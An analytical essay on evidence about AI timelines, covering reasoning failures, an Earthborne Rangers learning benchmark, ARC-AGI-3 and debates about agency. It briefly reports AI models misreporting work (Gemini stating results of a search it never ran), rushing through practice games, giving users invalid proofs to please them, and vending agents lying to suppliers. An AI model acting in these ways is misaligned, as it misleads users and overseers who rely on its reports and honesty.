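Sotala's main explanation is that models apply a stored pattern without examining the problem in front of them. Coaches in the training data often ask several questions at once, so the model does too, regardless of its instructions. Investigators in stories often go undercover, so the agents do the same. This resembles Thane Ruthenis's bear case, which Sotala quotes and considered the most plausible near-term forecast.

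People do this too. During a power cut, Sotala once thought that he might as well play a video game. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, an October 2025 post that cites Sotala's examples, argues that people sometimes confuse the present situation with old associations, but that they also have a distinct ability that appears to be missing from language models, which seem to have "nothing but the dream-pieces".

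The explanation works well for the stories. Claude usually corrected a mistake once Sotala pointed it out, so it had the relevant knowledge and hadn't used it. (One commenter noted that real law enforcement officers sometimes pose as members of another agency, which makes the health inspectors a weak example.) The explanation works less well for the sliding puzzle. Another commenter suggested that the puzzle is easy for people because they have watched objects move for thousands of hours, while a model has seen few boards drawn in text. Sotala listed poor spatial reasoning as a separate problem. If poor spatial reasoning caused the failure, the puzzle tests something narrower than the ability to handle new problems.

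Sotala's explanation led him to predict that models would keep improving on benchmarks and in mathematics, programming and logic, where a computer can generate and check endless examples, but would produce few novel results and generalise little outside those fields. The part about novel results has done badly. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth wrote that it might be time to "revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, followed in November. Neither result is much evidence about fields where answers are hard to check.

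### Conservation of expected evidence

Sotala's claims look inconsistent because he treats failing a task as strong evidence against short timelines but passing it as no evidence for them.

Probability theory limits such asymmetries through a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Before you make an observation, the average of the beliefs you might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each, must equal the belief you hold now. If S is the short view and F is a failure, then

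P(S) = P(F) × P(S | F) + P(not F) × P(S | not F)

The first product is the probability that the short view is right and the model fails, and the second is the probability that the short view is right and the model succeeds. Since the model must either fail or succeed, the two products add up to the probability of the short view.

Suppose an observer initially considers short and long timelines equally likely, and thinks failure has a probability of 0.6 if timelines are short and 0.9 if they are long.

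1. The overall probability of failure is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.
2. After a failure, the probability of the short view is 0.3 / 0.75 = 40%.
3. After a success, it is 0.2 / 0.25 = 80%.
4. The average is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%, which is where the observer started.

The success moves the observer's estimate by 30 percentage points and the failure by only 10, because the success was a third as likely as the failure. If an observer would become more sceptical after a failure but would not change their view after a success, then before the test they expect to become more sceptical on average, so they should already be more sceptical.

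The figure of 0.6 is generous to Sotala, because Kokotajlo and colleagues, who held the short view, expected such failures into 2026.

### Published tasks and fresh ones

Sotala follows the rule, because his claims about failure and success concern different tests. The models failed tasks that, as far as he knew, no company had specifically trained them on. The successes he planned to ignore would come after companies had read his post. If Claude had solved the sliding puzzle when he first asked, he could consistently have counted that as evidence for the short view.

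How much a later success should count depends on the chance that a company has trained its model on the task. Call this chance q, and assume that a model trained on the task always succeeds. If an untrained model succeeds with probability s, then

P(success) = q + (1 − q)s

In the example above, s is 0.4 on the short view and 0.1 on the long view. An observer who starts at even odds should then update as follows:

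| Chance of training on the task | Chance of failure | Short view after a failure | Short view after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 40% | 56% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 40% | 51% |
| 100% | 0% | (cannot happen) | 50% |

So Sotala's asymmetry is nearly right for a task that companies have probably trained on. If the probability of training is 90%, a success provides almost no evidence, but a failure is as informative as before. The averages are still 50%, because the observer now expects a failure only 7.5% of the time. A success provides "zero evidence" only if training on the task is certain, and people outside the companies rarely know that.

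We therefore need fresh tasks of the same kind to learn whether models can handle new problems. Sotala told a commenter that he expected models to learn all his examples and to keep showing "puzzling deficiencies" in important tasks that nobody had trained them on. As stated, that prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong, because with millions of people looking, somebody will always find another puzzling mistake, as happened with the car wash question. It would be useful only if somebody decided beforehand which tasks would count and reported the successes too.

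One person quoted in the post came close to doing this. About two years earlier, they had written ten logic puzzles to measure progress towards AGI and decided that they would "freak out" if a language model solved them. DeepSeek's model solved two and o3-mini solved three. This is better evidence than a collection of failures, because the puzzles were written before the models came out and the count includes the puzzles the models solved.

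Tic-tac-toe shows the difference between old tasks and fresh ones. In August 2025, a commenter found that GPT-5 without reasoning still lost to a fork, but the reasoning version blocked the fork and won. By then, a company could easily have trained on the game. The commenter then lost again at a version played on a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, a somewhat fresher task, though the model moved first and the commenter admitted they probably hadn't played well.

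### Inability or unreliability

Readers soon reported that newer models could solve the sliding puzzle. OpenAI's o3 got the answer, 15 moves, by writing a breadth-first search in Python. This program lists every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until the target appears, so the first solution it finds is always a shortest one. o4-mini also answered 15 and listed valid moves, though it didn't find the short proof from adding up the distances. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same search correctly but never ran it, and incorrectly answered 23.

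Writing a program is a sensible way to solve the puzzle, and Claude had done so when Sotala asked about the method first. But he had already accepted that models could learn to do each of his tasks. He was worried about the next unfamiliar problem, and Gemini's answer suggests why. It included the right method and a warning that searching by hand would be error-prone, but then gave a result for a search that Gemini hadn't carried out.

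One commenter tried the puzzle as a language model would have to, without drawing, copying or deleting. They forgot that they had moved Star, mixed up the current position with the target, and repeatedly had to write that they had made a mistake. They did find a 15-move solution and were 80% confident in it. Another reader objected that seeing the text laid out in rows still gave the commenter an advantage over a model. The experiment suggests that some of Claude's errors come from the conditions it works under, but Claude, unlike the commenter, mostly didn't notice its errors.

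A researcher who had spent months on this question gave a more general reply, arguing that it is very hard to distinguish a model that can't do something from one that does it unreliably and is getting better. Suppose a task takes 15 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will complete the task only 46% of the time, even though it can do every step. If its accuracy rises to 99% per step, it will succeed 86% of the time. To the researcher, the ability to keep track of a game board seemed to be improving in this way. They were less sure about generalising to unfamiliar problems, partly because nobody has a good way to decide what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of what people have written.

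One reader found that o4-mini played chess worse than the older GPT-4o. o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves, while GPT-4o played 24 good moves before it began hallucinating pieces. A single game is weak evidence, but we would not expect this result if reliability were improving steadily.

### Why Sotala changed an estimate

In his original post, Sotala was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. He argued that longer reasoning doesn't help if it goes in the wrong direction or includes illegal moves. For example, Claude had "double-checked" its solution to a sliding puzzle several times without finding the mistakes.

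A commenter replied that training models to reason was still at an early stage. Reasoning traces had reached only about 30,000 to 70,000 tokens, and the commenter thought they could grow about another twentyfold, as they already had from 2,000 to 40,000. The commenter suggested that the failures might be like optical illusions, which people can learn to correct for with feedback. Long training in reasoning seemed to be the only stage that gave models such feedback. The commenter proposed checking whether Sotala's observations still held in late 2025 or early 2026.

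Sotala disagreed about the illusions, because the failures seemed to him central to how the models reason. He admitted that this was a strong intuition with no rigorous argument behind it. He also hadn't noticed much improvement in Claude's fiction when it reasoned first. But when he considered how reasoning models might overcome the failures, if they could, he found some fairly simple ways. A coaching model could check its reply against each instruction, and a model writing a story could repeatedly check for anything that was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier passage. Companies could then train the model on the corrected answers so that it would get them right at the first attempt.

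By the end of that comment, Sotala had cut his confidence from 70% to "something like 30% at most", and he edited the post to say so. He changed his mind because he had thought of general habits that would catch many kinds of error, not because of a new model or test result. This undermined his reason for expecting each fix to work only on its own task.

He told another commenter that he still expected AGI to need "at least a few breakthroughs more", and said he had never meant that the present type of model could not get there at all. The post has apparently become milder too. The podcast version of *Surprising LLM reasoning failures* begins with the claim that current approaches "won't get us AGI", without the later qualification about new breakthroughs.

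### Why generalisation matters for timelines

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), written a year earlier by the researcher who raised the problem of unreliability, explains why the problem matters. The essay defines general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. If language models can't reason this way, and making them larger or adding tools can't make up for it, AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away. If they can, Aschenbrenner's forecast of an automated AI researcher by 2027 becomes much more plausible.

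The essay's evidence against generality aged quickly. It reported that models were bad at rearranging coloured blocks, and almost always failed when researchers disguised the problem with strange words. Four months later, its author added a note that o1-preview did much better at both versions and that this should move readers significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally. A benchmark of planning problems that the essay cited turned out to include meetings that nobody could have scheduled. (As in the river crossings with no solution, a model's failure there shows nothing.)

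An observer's answer to this question can matter more to their forecast than any particular failure. Suppose they think that AI able to replace the best researchers has a 15% chance of arriving within five years if reasoning models don't overcome the failures to generalise, and a 60% chance if they do. At Sotala's original 70% confidence that they wouldn't, the overall chance of arrival is about 29%. At 30%, it is about 47%. That shift of 18 percentage points is nearly twice what the failed task produced in the earlier example. (The 15% and 60% are illustrative, not Sotala's.)

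A breakthrough could come soon, which is why the 15% is not zero. One reader of the 2024 essay argued in a reply that a missing ingredient mostly makes timelines more uncertain. If somebody found it, a smaller system might suddenly compete with the largest models, and powerful AI could arrive earlier than the trend suggests. Another reader expected language models to find a better type of AI by automating the search for new algorithms.

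AI may also transform the world without being general. A commenter on Sotala's post imagined a system that makes basic mistakes wherever it lacks training but is superhuman at what it has practised, including finding its own weaknesses and creating training data to fix them. That system would keep failing new tasks like Sotala's while getting better at everything anyone considered important. Such failures are likely on this version of the short view, so they are only weak evidence against it.

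### Alice's brothers and sisters

Sotala's examples came from informal use, usually with one or a few attempts each. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested generalisation under more controlled conditions. They asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They changed only the numbers in the problem, all seven or less, and ran at least 30 trials for each combination of model, numbers and instructions.

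A model that understood the problem should do about equally well whatever the numbers are. But GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. On average, GPT-4o answered 59% correctly, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Other ordinary language models did much worse, and some never gave a correct answer.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models lacked some basic skill by asking easier questions about the same family description, such as how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1. Nearly all the models did well, and the large swings mostly disappeared. So the models could do the arithmetic and knew that Alice was a girl, but did not reliably count her among her brother's sisters. An earlier version of the paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024),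 reports that adding "Alice is female" raised the scores, although the word "she" had already made that clear.

Publishing the problem also made it possible to test Sotala's claim about training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out shortly after the original problem and solved it almost perfectly, even with Bob in place of Alice, but did much worse on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob in the family. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original had been in its training data. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score on that problem rose from almost zero to nearly perfect for most sets of numbers, but it still did badly on the version with both Alice and Bob.

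Sotala would have predicted this, and it shows that success on a published task can be nearly worthless as evidence. It doesn't show that all training works this way, because training a small model on many near-identical examples of one type of question does little to make it learn anything more general.

Training in reasoning had broader effects. Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on less well-known versions, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. This table compares some of their scores with the same models' scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition:

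| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69% | 7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.3% |

The last two models support Sotala's suspicion of benchmarks, since they did about as well as the others on competition mathematics but almost never solved the friends problems. The first model is evidence against his original view of reasoning, because practice at reasoning about other things evidently carried over. Its developers had trained it on a small set of worked reasoning examples unrelated to Alice, and it got 70% of the friends problems right. The largest ordinary models, including the one DeepSeek used to build R1, averaged well below 20% across the friends problem and two harder ones.

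The open reasoning models' scores still varied widely when only the numbers in a problem changed. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% and varied little, but Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these models had trained on similar questions. They also acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, so a weakness in counting people in groups could explain a lot of the results.

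All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. A more useful test would give the latest models many new types of simple problem, chosen beforehand and kept private. Suppose an observer thinks the short and long views are equally likely, and expects a 15% chance of large swings in performance if the short view is right and a 40% chance if the long view is right. Finding large swings would lower the observer's probability for the short view to 27%, and finding steady performance would raise it to 59%. Unlike a rerun of Sotala's sliding puzzle, this test could change the observer's estimate substantially in either direction.

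## A card game that tests learning from practice

Most of the tests described so far gave a model a task and recorded whether it succeeded. But people usually get better at an unfamiliar task with practice, so a failed first attempt is a poor guide to how they will do after a month. In July 2026, Epoch AI published a benchmark that uses a board game few people have played to measure whether AI models also improve with practice. The leading models at the time hardly improved, but by the end of the year several models did.

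### Patel's argument about learning on the job

A year earlier, Dwarkesh Patel had argued that this was the main ability AI lacked. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays. These are short, language-only tasks, so they should suit a language model. Patel rated the models' work five out of ten. It bothered him more that their work stayed at five, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

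He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone in the following way. A student plays until the first mistake, then the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone like this, however good the notes become, but most users can only teach a model through written instructions.

Patel admitted that models do learn within a session. If he rewrote a bad paragraph, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but the model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Replacing the session's history with a summary didn't fully solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. Reinforcement learning could teach a model new skills, but somebody had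 to build a practice environment for each one, and his editors had never needed that.

He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Companies could automate many tasks, but an AI that never learns the job can't replace a person who does. He gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032.

That date was seven years away, so it fits neither the short view nor the long one. Patel's argument counts against AI replacing workers in the next few years, but it doesn't imply that their jobs are safe for decades. He expected very fast progress once models could learn on the job, because thousands of copies could pool what they learned. His argument supports the long view mainly through his further claim that the computing power used for training can't keep growing fourfold a year after 2030. He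 thought that if models still couldn't learn on the job by then, the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply.

In December 2025, AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes this training pointless, or they won't, "which means AGI is not imminent". Patel also wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

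### Thirty games without improvement

Earthborne Rangers is a card game in which the player explores a wilderness, gets past creatures and obstacles, and completes objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) says its researchers wanted a game at which models started out weak but nothing obvious prevented them from improving. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it the way Fable 5 had memorised parts of Pokémon FireRed. It needs very little spatial reasoning, so poor vision should not be the main obstacle. It requires both long-term strategy and good decisions each turn. The part used in the benchmark takes a person two to four hours to play, and mastering the game can take dozens of attempts.

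Each model played the same five in-game days 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could complete up to 21 objectives. Only the last 20% of games counted, so a model could experiment in the first 8 of 10 games or the first 24 of 30. The software regularly compressed the history to make room, so the researchers encouraged models to keep notes to avoid losing what they had learned.

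Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same after 30 games as at the start, far below the expert baseline of 20, which came from one experienced player's memory of a recent game. But Epoch AI thought the models' first games were better than many beginners' would be, and guessed that a new human player would complete between zero and eight objectives. The three models also did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

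The models' main weakness was a rule called fatigue. The player begins each day with a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, so careless play shortens the day. The published averages fit a simple formula,

R = 24 / (f + 1)

where R is the number of rounds in a day and f is the fatigue taken per round. (The extra 1 is presumably the card drawn each round.) An expert takes 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got 7.7, while random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3. The models kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with whatever was draining their deck, and 30 games of this did not teach them to stop.

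They also experimented too little. Players choose their own deck, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst, so it makes sense to try different ones in the practice games. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter or a fifth as many types of deck as the much older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice games as quickly as possible to reach the games that counted.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. With it, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. (A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.) So bad note-taking was only part of the problem. The models also had trouble using good notes that someone else had written.

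### Why this was better evidence than a blunder

The result deserved more weight than a viral mistake. A year before the test, Patel had said which ability was missing, and Epoch AI designed the test to measure that ability. The researchers chose a game that models started out playing badly, but they did not search for one that models failed to learn. They also planned to test new models and publish the results, so successes would count as well as failures.

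Still, the short view did not rule out this result. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied to Patel's 2025 essay that their only serious disagreement was about continual learning, and gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* describes companies retraining their models weekly and then daily, with a "janky" version of continual learning in early 2027 and better versions later that year. Someone who believed this in July 2026 would not have expected models to learn like people yet, but might have expected at least some improvement over 30 games.

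Suppose the flat scores had a probability of 0.85 on the long view and 0.6 on the short view. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so an observer who started at even odds would move to 59% for the long view. Most of the blunders in earlier sections justified a smaller change.

It would be smaller if the test prevented models from showing what they could do. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark in July, praised the game but was less sure what it measured, saying that it "may measure continual learning". The auditors also criticised how the benchmark handled notes and compressed the history. They found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, and suggested forcing the models to reorganise the notes. Epoch AI declined, because it considers keeping useful notes part of the ability being tested. That seems reasonable for a test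 of learning on the job, since an employee also has to decide what to write down. But low scores then show only how well models learn with this particular kind of memory.

### What newer models learned

A higher score in the last games does not prove that a model has learned, because a stronger model may simply play better from the start. To separate the two, Epoch AI began running a second version in which the model plays only two games and knows that both count. The learning score is

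G = S₁₀ − S₂

where S₁₀ is the better of the last two games in a run of ten, and S₂ is the better of the two games played without practice.

At the time of the audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models two or three. Ou describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games, almost as much as people do.

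By then, Epoch AI had also collected a better human baseline. It recruited 15 people with varying experience and paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, to play for up to 60 hours through a similar text interface. Thirteen finished, and the best completed all 21 objectives. Their learning scores are not quite comparable with the models', because the human scores measure the difference between each person's first two games and last two. People knew that their early games did not count and may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch AI read the records and found nobody deliberately playing badly in those games.

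GPT-6 Astra's improvement was harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the profile page of one of the benchmark's researchers, it got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The card let it avoid most of the difficulty of fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how strong it was, and the best human player had exploited it too. Epoch AI banned the card so that the benchmark would not depend on one trick. That makes sense for future tests, but practice also helps players discover such tricks. Since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best person.

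The learning score also partly protects against the problem Sotala raised, that companies may train their models on a published test. A model trained on Earthborne Rangers should play well in its first game, which would raise S₂ as well as S₁₀ and leave less room for improvement. Training on many other games that reward practice could raise the learning score, but a model that learned new games better as a result would have gained much of the ability Patel was asking for.

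An observer whose confidence in the long view had risen to 59% in July should therefore have lowered it again. Patel's 2025 view allowed for early progress in 2026, and even Erdil expects rapid progress at games, so the improvement was not very surprising on longer timelines. If the improvement had a probability of 0.35 on the long view and 0.6 on the short view, the observer's confidence in the long view should fall to 45%.

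### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The organisation ARC Prize makes puzzles and games that are meant to be new to the models that attempt them. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and presents its benchmarks as measures of how far AI is from AGI.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize included only puzzles that people had already solved. Leading reasoning models scored only a few per cent at first, but within about a year the best had overtaken the average person.

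ARC-AGI-3, which Willison dates to March 2026, tests something closer to learning on the job. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan how to reach the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games and that people can solve all of them. The benchmark also counts actions, because a player who needs fewer has learned from less experience. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this excludes people who failed, it is a somewhat harder standard than the typical person would set.

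Astra's score depended heavily on its memory. With the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7%. With a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, it scored 99.9%. With this second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7%.

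The benchmark's designers now find that once a leading model understands how a game works, it is usually about as efficient as people. Before the launch, they had expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need many more actions than a person.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not call Astra AGI. This is consistent with what it said when it launched the benchmark, which was that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived. It also has sound reasons. The games are small and predictable, and each has a definite goal, which is rarely true of a job. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra still lost more than a third of the available points when using it.

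A perfect score on these tests would not prove that anyone has built AGI, but people who took low scores as evidence that AGI was far off should take the high scores as evidence that it is closer. ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

### Substitutes for human learning

People with short timelines often reply to Patel that AI does not have to learn the way people do. It might be enough for a model to keep its whole history in context, write good notes or be retrained often.

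The evidence for long contexts is promising but uneven. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* summarises CL-Bench, a test of continual learning in six fields, from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks. Like Epoch AI's learning score, the benchmark separates what a model learned during the test from what it could already do. Keeping the earlier work in context worked better than products designed to give models a memory. In Earthborne Rangers, however, a longer context helped some models and hurt others. Claude Fable 5 completed about 2.5 more objectives when it could hold more history before the software compressed it, while GPT-5.5 completed nearly three fewer.

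Models' written notes have improved over the past year. The models of July 2026 gained almost nothing from theirs, but Epoch AI has since found that more capable models write better notes and learn more. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a shorthand to record object positions, the rules it had discovered and the order of its next moves. Claude's progress in Pokémon Red also depended partly on better notes. These improvements don't answer Patel's point about the saxophone, though. A card game described in text is close to the ideal case for notes, because a player can put almost everything worth knowing into words. An editor's sense of what will interest an audience is much harder to write down.

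*AI 2027* relies on frequent retraining as a substitute for learning from practice, and companies do replace their models often. Epoch AI lists eight record-setting models released between 7 August 2025 and 9 June 2026, about one every six weeks. These releases can make practice unnecessary for some tasks, as the rapid improvement at Slay the Spire suggests. But a new general model does not retain what a particular employer taught the old one. To preserve that, a company would have to keep retraining a model on the company's own work, and frequent public releases are only weak evidence that this would succeed.

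Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly shared Patel's 2032 forecast at the time, thought it could. In a reply to the 2025 essay, Greenblatt argued that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. AI was worse at judging its own work and needed more examples, but both were differences of degree and were shrinking. Greenblatt guessed that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's transcript problem, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

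Greenblatt also argued that AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as people do. A person's brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,000 lifetimes' worth. An AI that learned as much from each operation as a person does would therefore become vastly superhuman almost immediately, and AI can probably automate research well before it is vastly superhuman.

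So far, the substitutes have not made models good enough to work as employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. This result fits Patel's argument, but it does not show that poor learning was the cause, because a model can also fall short if it has bad judgement or misunderstands the task.

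### Why Patel changed his mind

On 13 November 2026, Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) adds that AI should then match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

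He gave two main reasons. One was evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, including METR's estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI had also reported that, over a single summer, the heaviest AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000. The other was progress in mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

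Patel thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics AI is best at. Much of it involves persistently trying many ideas and connecting results from neighbouring fields, and researchers can test whether an idea works by running an experiment. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new mathematical questions. But AI companies mostly want better models and care less about new theory, so he expects this weakness to matter less in their research than in mathematics.

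In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, he still said that models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he had changed his view of whether AI needs those abilities first. If models can automate AI research without them, the research could compress as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and he expects that progress to supply the general abilities that are missing now.

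This weakens the link between the card game and timelines, but only if AI research needs less learning on the job than video editing does. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that researchers already have good measurements, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. That reply is convincing for the parts of research where a number shows whether an idea worked, but less so for research taste, which people develop over years of experience.

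Patel also suggested measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and Epoch AI's card game test measures something very similar. In 2025, he would have seen a bad result on such a test as a reason to expect that AI wouldn't take over most jobs for years. Now he could accept the same result and still expect automated AI research in 2027.

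## The dispute over whether agents' failures should lengthen timelines

Patel's position in November 2026 was that AI might automate its own research while still being unable to do his editors' job. This idea was already central to *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from July 2025 between Tsvi, who writes about existential risk, and Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher. Demski took from *AI 2027* the idea that language models only need to keep getting better at what AI research requires, and can catch up on the rest later.

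Tsvi asked what justified this. People trying to build the first bridge make a bridge more likely, but we can't predict that they will finish within a few years without knowing how much of the problem they have solved. Tsvi thought AI still lacked the ability to form its own ideas instead of copying them. By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. Tsvi's probability was 1% or less.

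Moving someone from 1% to 30% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 42, or about 21 independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 each. An argument about one video game therefore could not have settled the dispute. Tsvi and Demski mostly discussed creativity, and the argument about embarrassing failures began in the comments.

### The argument from agency

Cole Wyeth, who researches AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, thought Tsvi had overlooked the best argument against confident short timelines. Wyeth wrote that language models are "really, really bad at agency" (roughly, getting things done), whatever one thinks of their creativity.

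He gave three examples. Claude had run Anthropic's shop so badly that a high school student would have done better. As far as he knew, no model had finished Pokémon with a harness that stayed the same throughout, and Claude 4 had hardly improved on its predecessor. Models also seemed to be bad at NetHack, an old dungeon game with randomly generated levels.

Wyeth was right about Claude 4 but out of date on Pokémon in general. In June 2025, Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 had described a second complete run of Pokémon Blue, in which the harness did not change. The other two examples were weak as well. Wyeth's view of NetHack came from dropping in on a conference, and nobody had put a high school student in charge of the shop. (The one person who tried the original vending simulation earned less than Claude's average.)

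Wyeth also cited METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete was growing exponentially in many fields, which had moved him slightly towards shorter timelines. But the fields that seemed to need the most agency were years behind, and progress in self-driving was much slower. He inferred that the more agency a task requires, the more slowly AI improves at it. That is one possible reading, but self-driving also differs from programming because it depends on perception and because a car that succeeds half the time is useless.

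He "weakly" suspected that serious research depends to some degree on agency and that a lack of it would eventually hold research back, but he did not claim that a bad shopkeeper can't be a good researcher. He also thought AI might speed up research only enough to offset the end of Moore's law, the decades-long trend towards cheaper computing. He concluded that nobody should be confident of short timelines.

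That conclusion needs less evidence than it may seem to. Wyeth counted only probabilities above 75% as high confidence, and Demski pointed out that his own estimates during the debate had been 60%, 50% and 30%. Wyeth replied that 60% by 2030 was still too high. Lowering a 60% estimate to 50% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so the question is whether the failures of 2025 were that strong as evidence.

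### Poor vision and weak motivation

One participant replied that Wyeth's examples depended on weaknesses other than poor agency. Claude could hardly see the game, and in the shop it had made bad deals more or less knowingly, because it tried to please people and was easy to trick. The participant asked Wyeth to define competent agency without relying on vision, motivation or resistance to manipulation.

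Wyeth refused to leave out the last of these. He argued that an agent has to resist bad but convincing ideas, including its own. Someone trying to prove a false theorem tends to end up at the strange cases where a true result no longer applies, so they act a little like an opponent looking for a weak point. The participant said this was different from the usual meaning of adversarial robustness and suggested calling it "robust self-verification", and Wyeth agreed.

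After the exchange, Wyeth was left with the narrower and more defensible claim that research requires an agent to catch its own mistakes. Claude's sale of a tungsten cube at a loss is poor evidence that it couldn't do this. Better evidence came from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that a list of moves was too long to work out but still gave one.

A more general form of the argument about motivation is that failures of agency are really failures of alignment, where the model could do the task but isn't trying to, or is trying to do something else. Demski had explained some bad proofs this way. He suspected that models understood what a valid step was but had learned to give users the proof they asked for instead of admitting they couldn't find one.

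Wyeth thought this might be an excuse, because if models lacked only the right goals, we should see them competently pursuing the wrong ones, and Claude in Mt. Moon was not competently pursuing anything. This was a good reply in 2025, but the vending agents of 2026, which lied to suppliers to increase their bank balance, look like competent agents with questionable goals. However, they ran on newer models, so they don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had the ability.

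### A sceptic who did not want the evidence

Tsvi, whose timelines were much longer than Wyeth's, did not think agency was a strong sign either way. He would not have been very surprised if self-driving started working soon or AI took over some jobs like managing vending machines. He thought more reinforcement learning could probably achieve this with what models already half understood. He also noted that chess programs beat the best human players in the last century by searching through possible moves, which is a way of finding a path to a goal. Wyeth answered that agency in chess is not agency in the real world, which is why there are superhuman chess programs but no superhuman autonomous drones.

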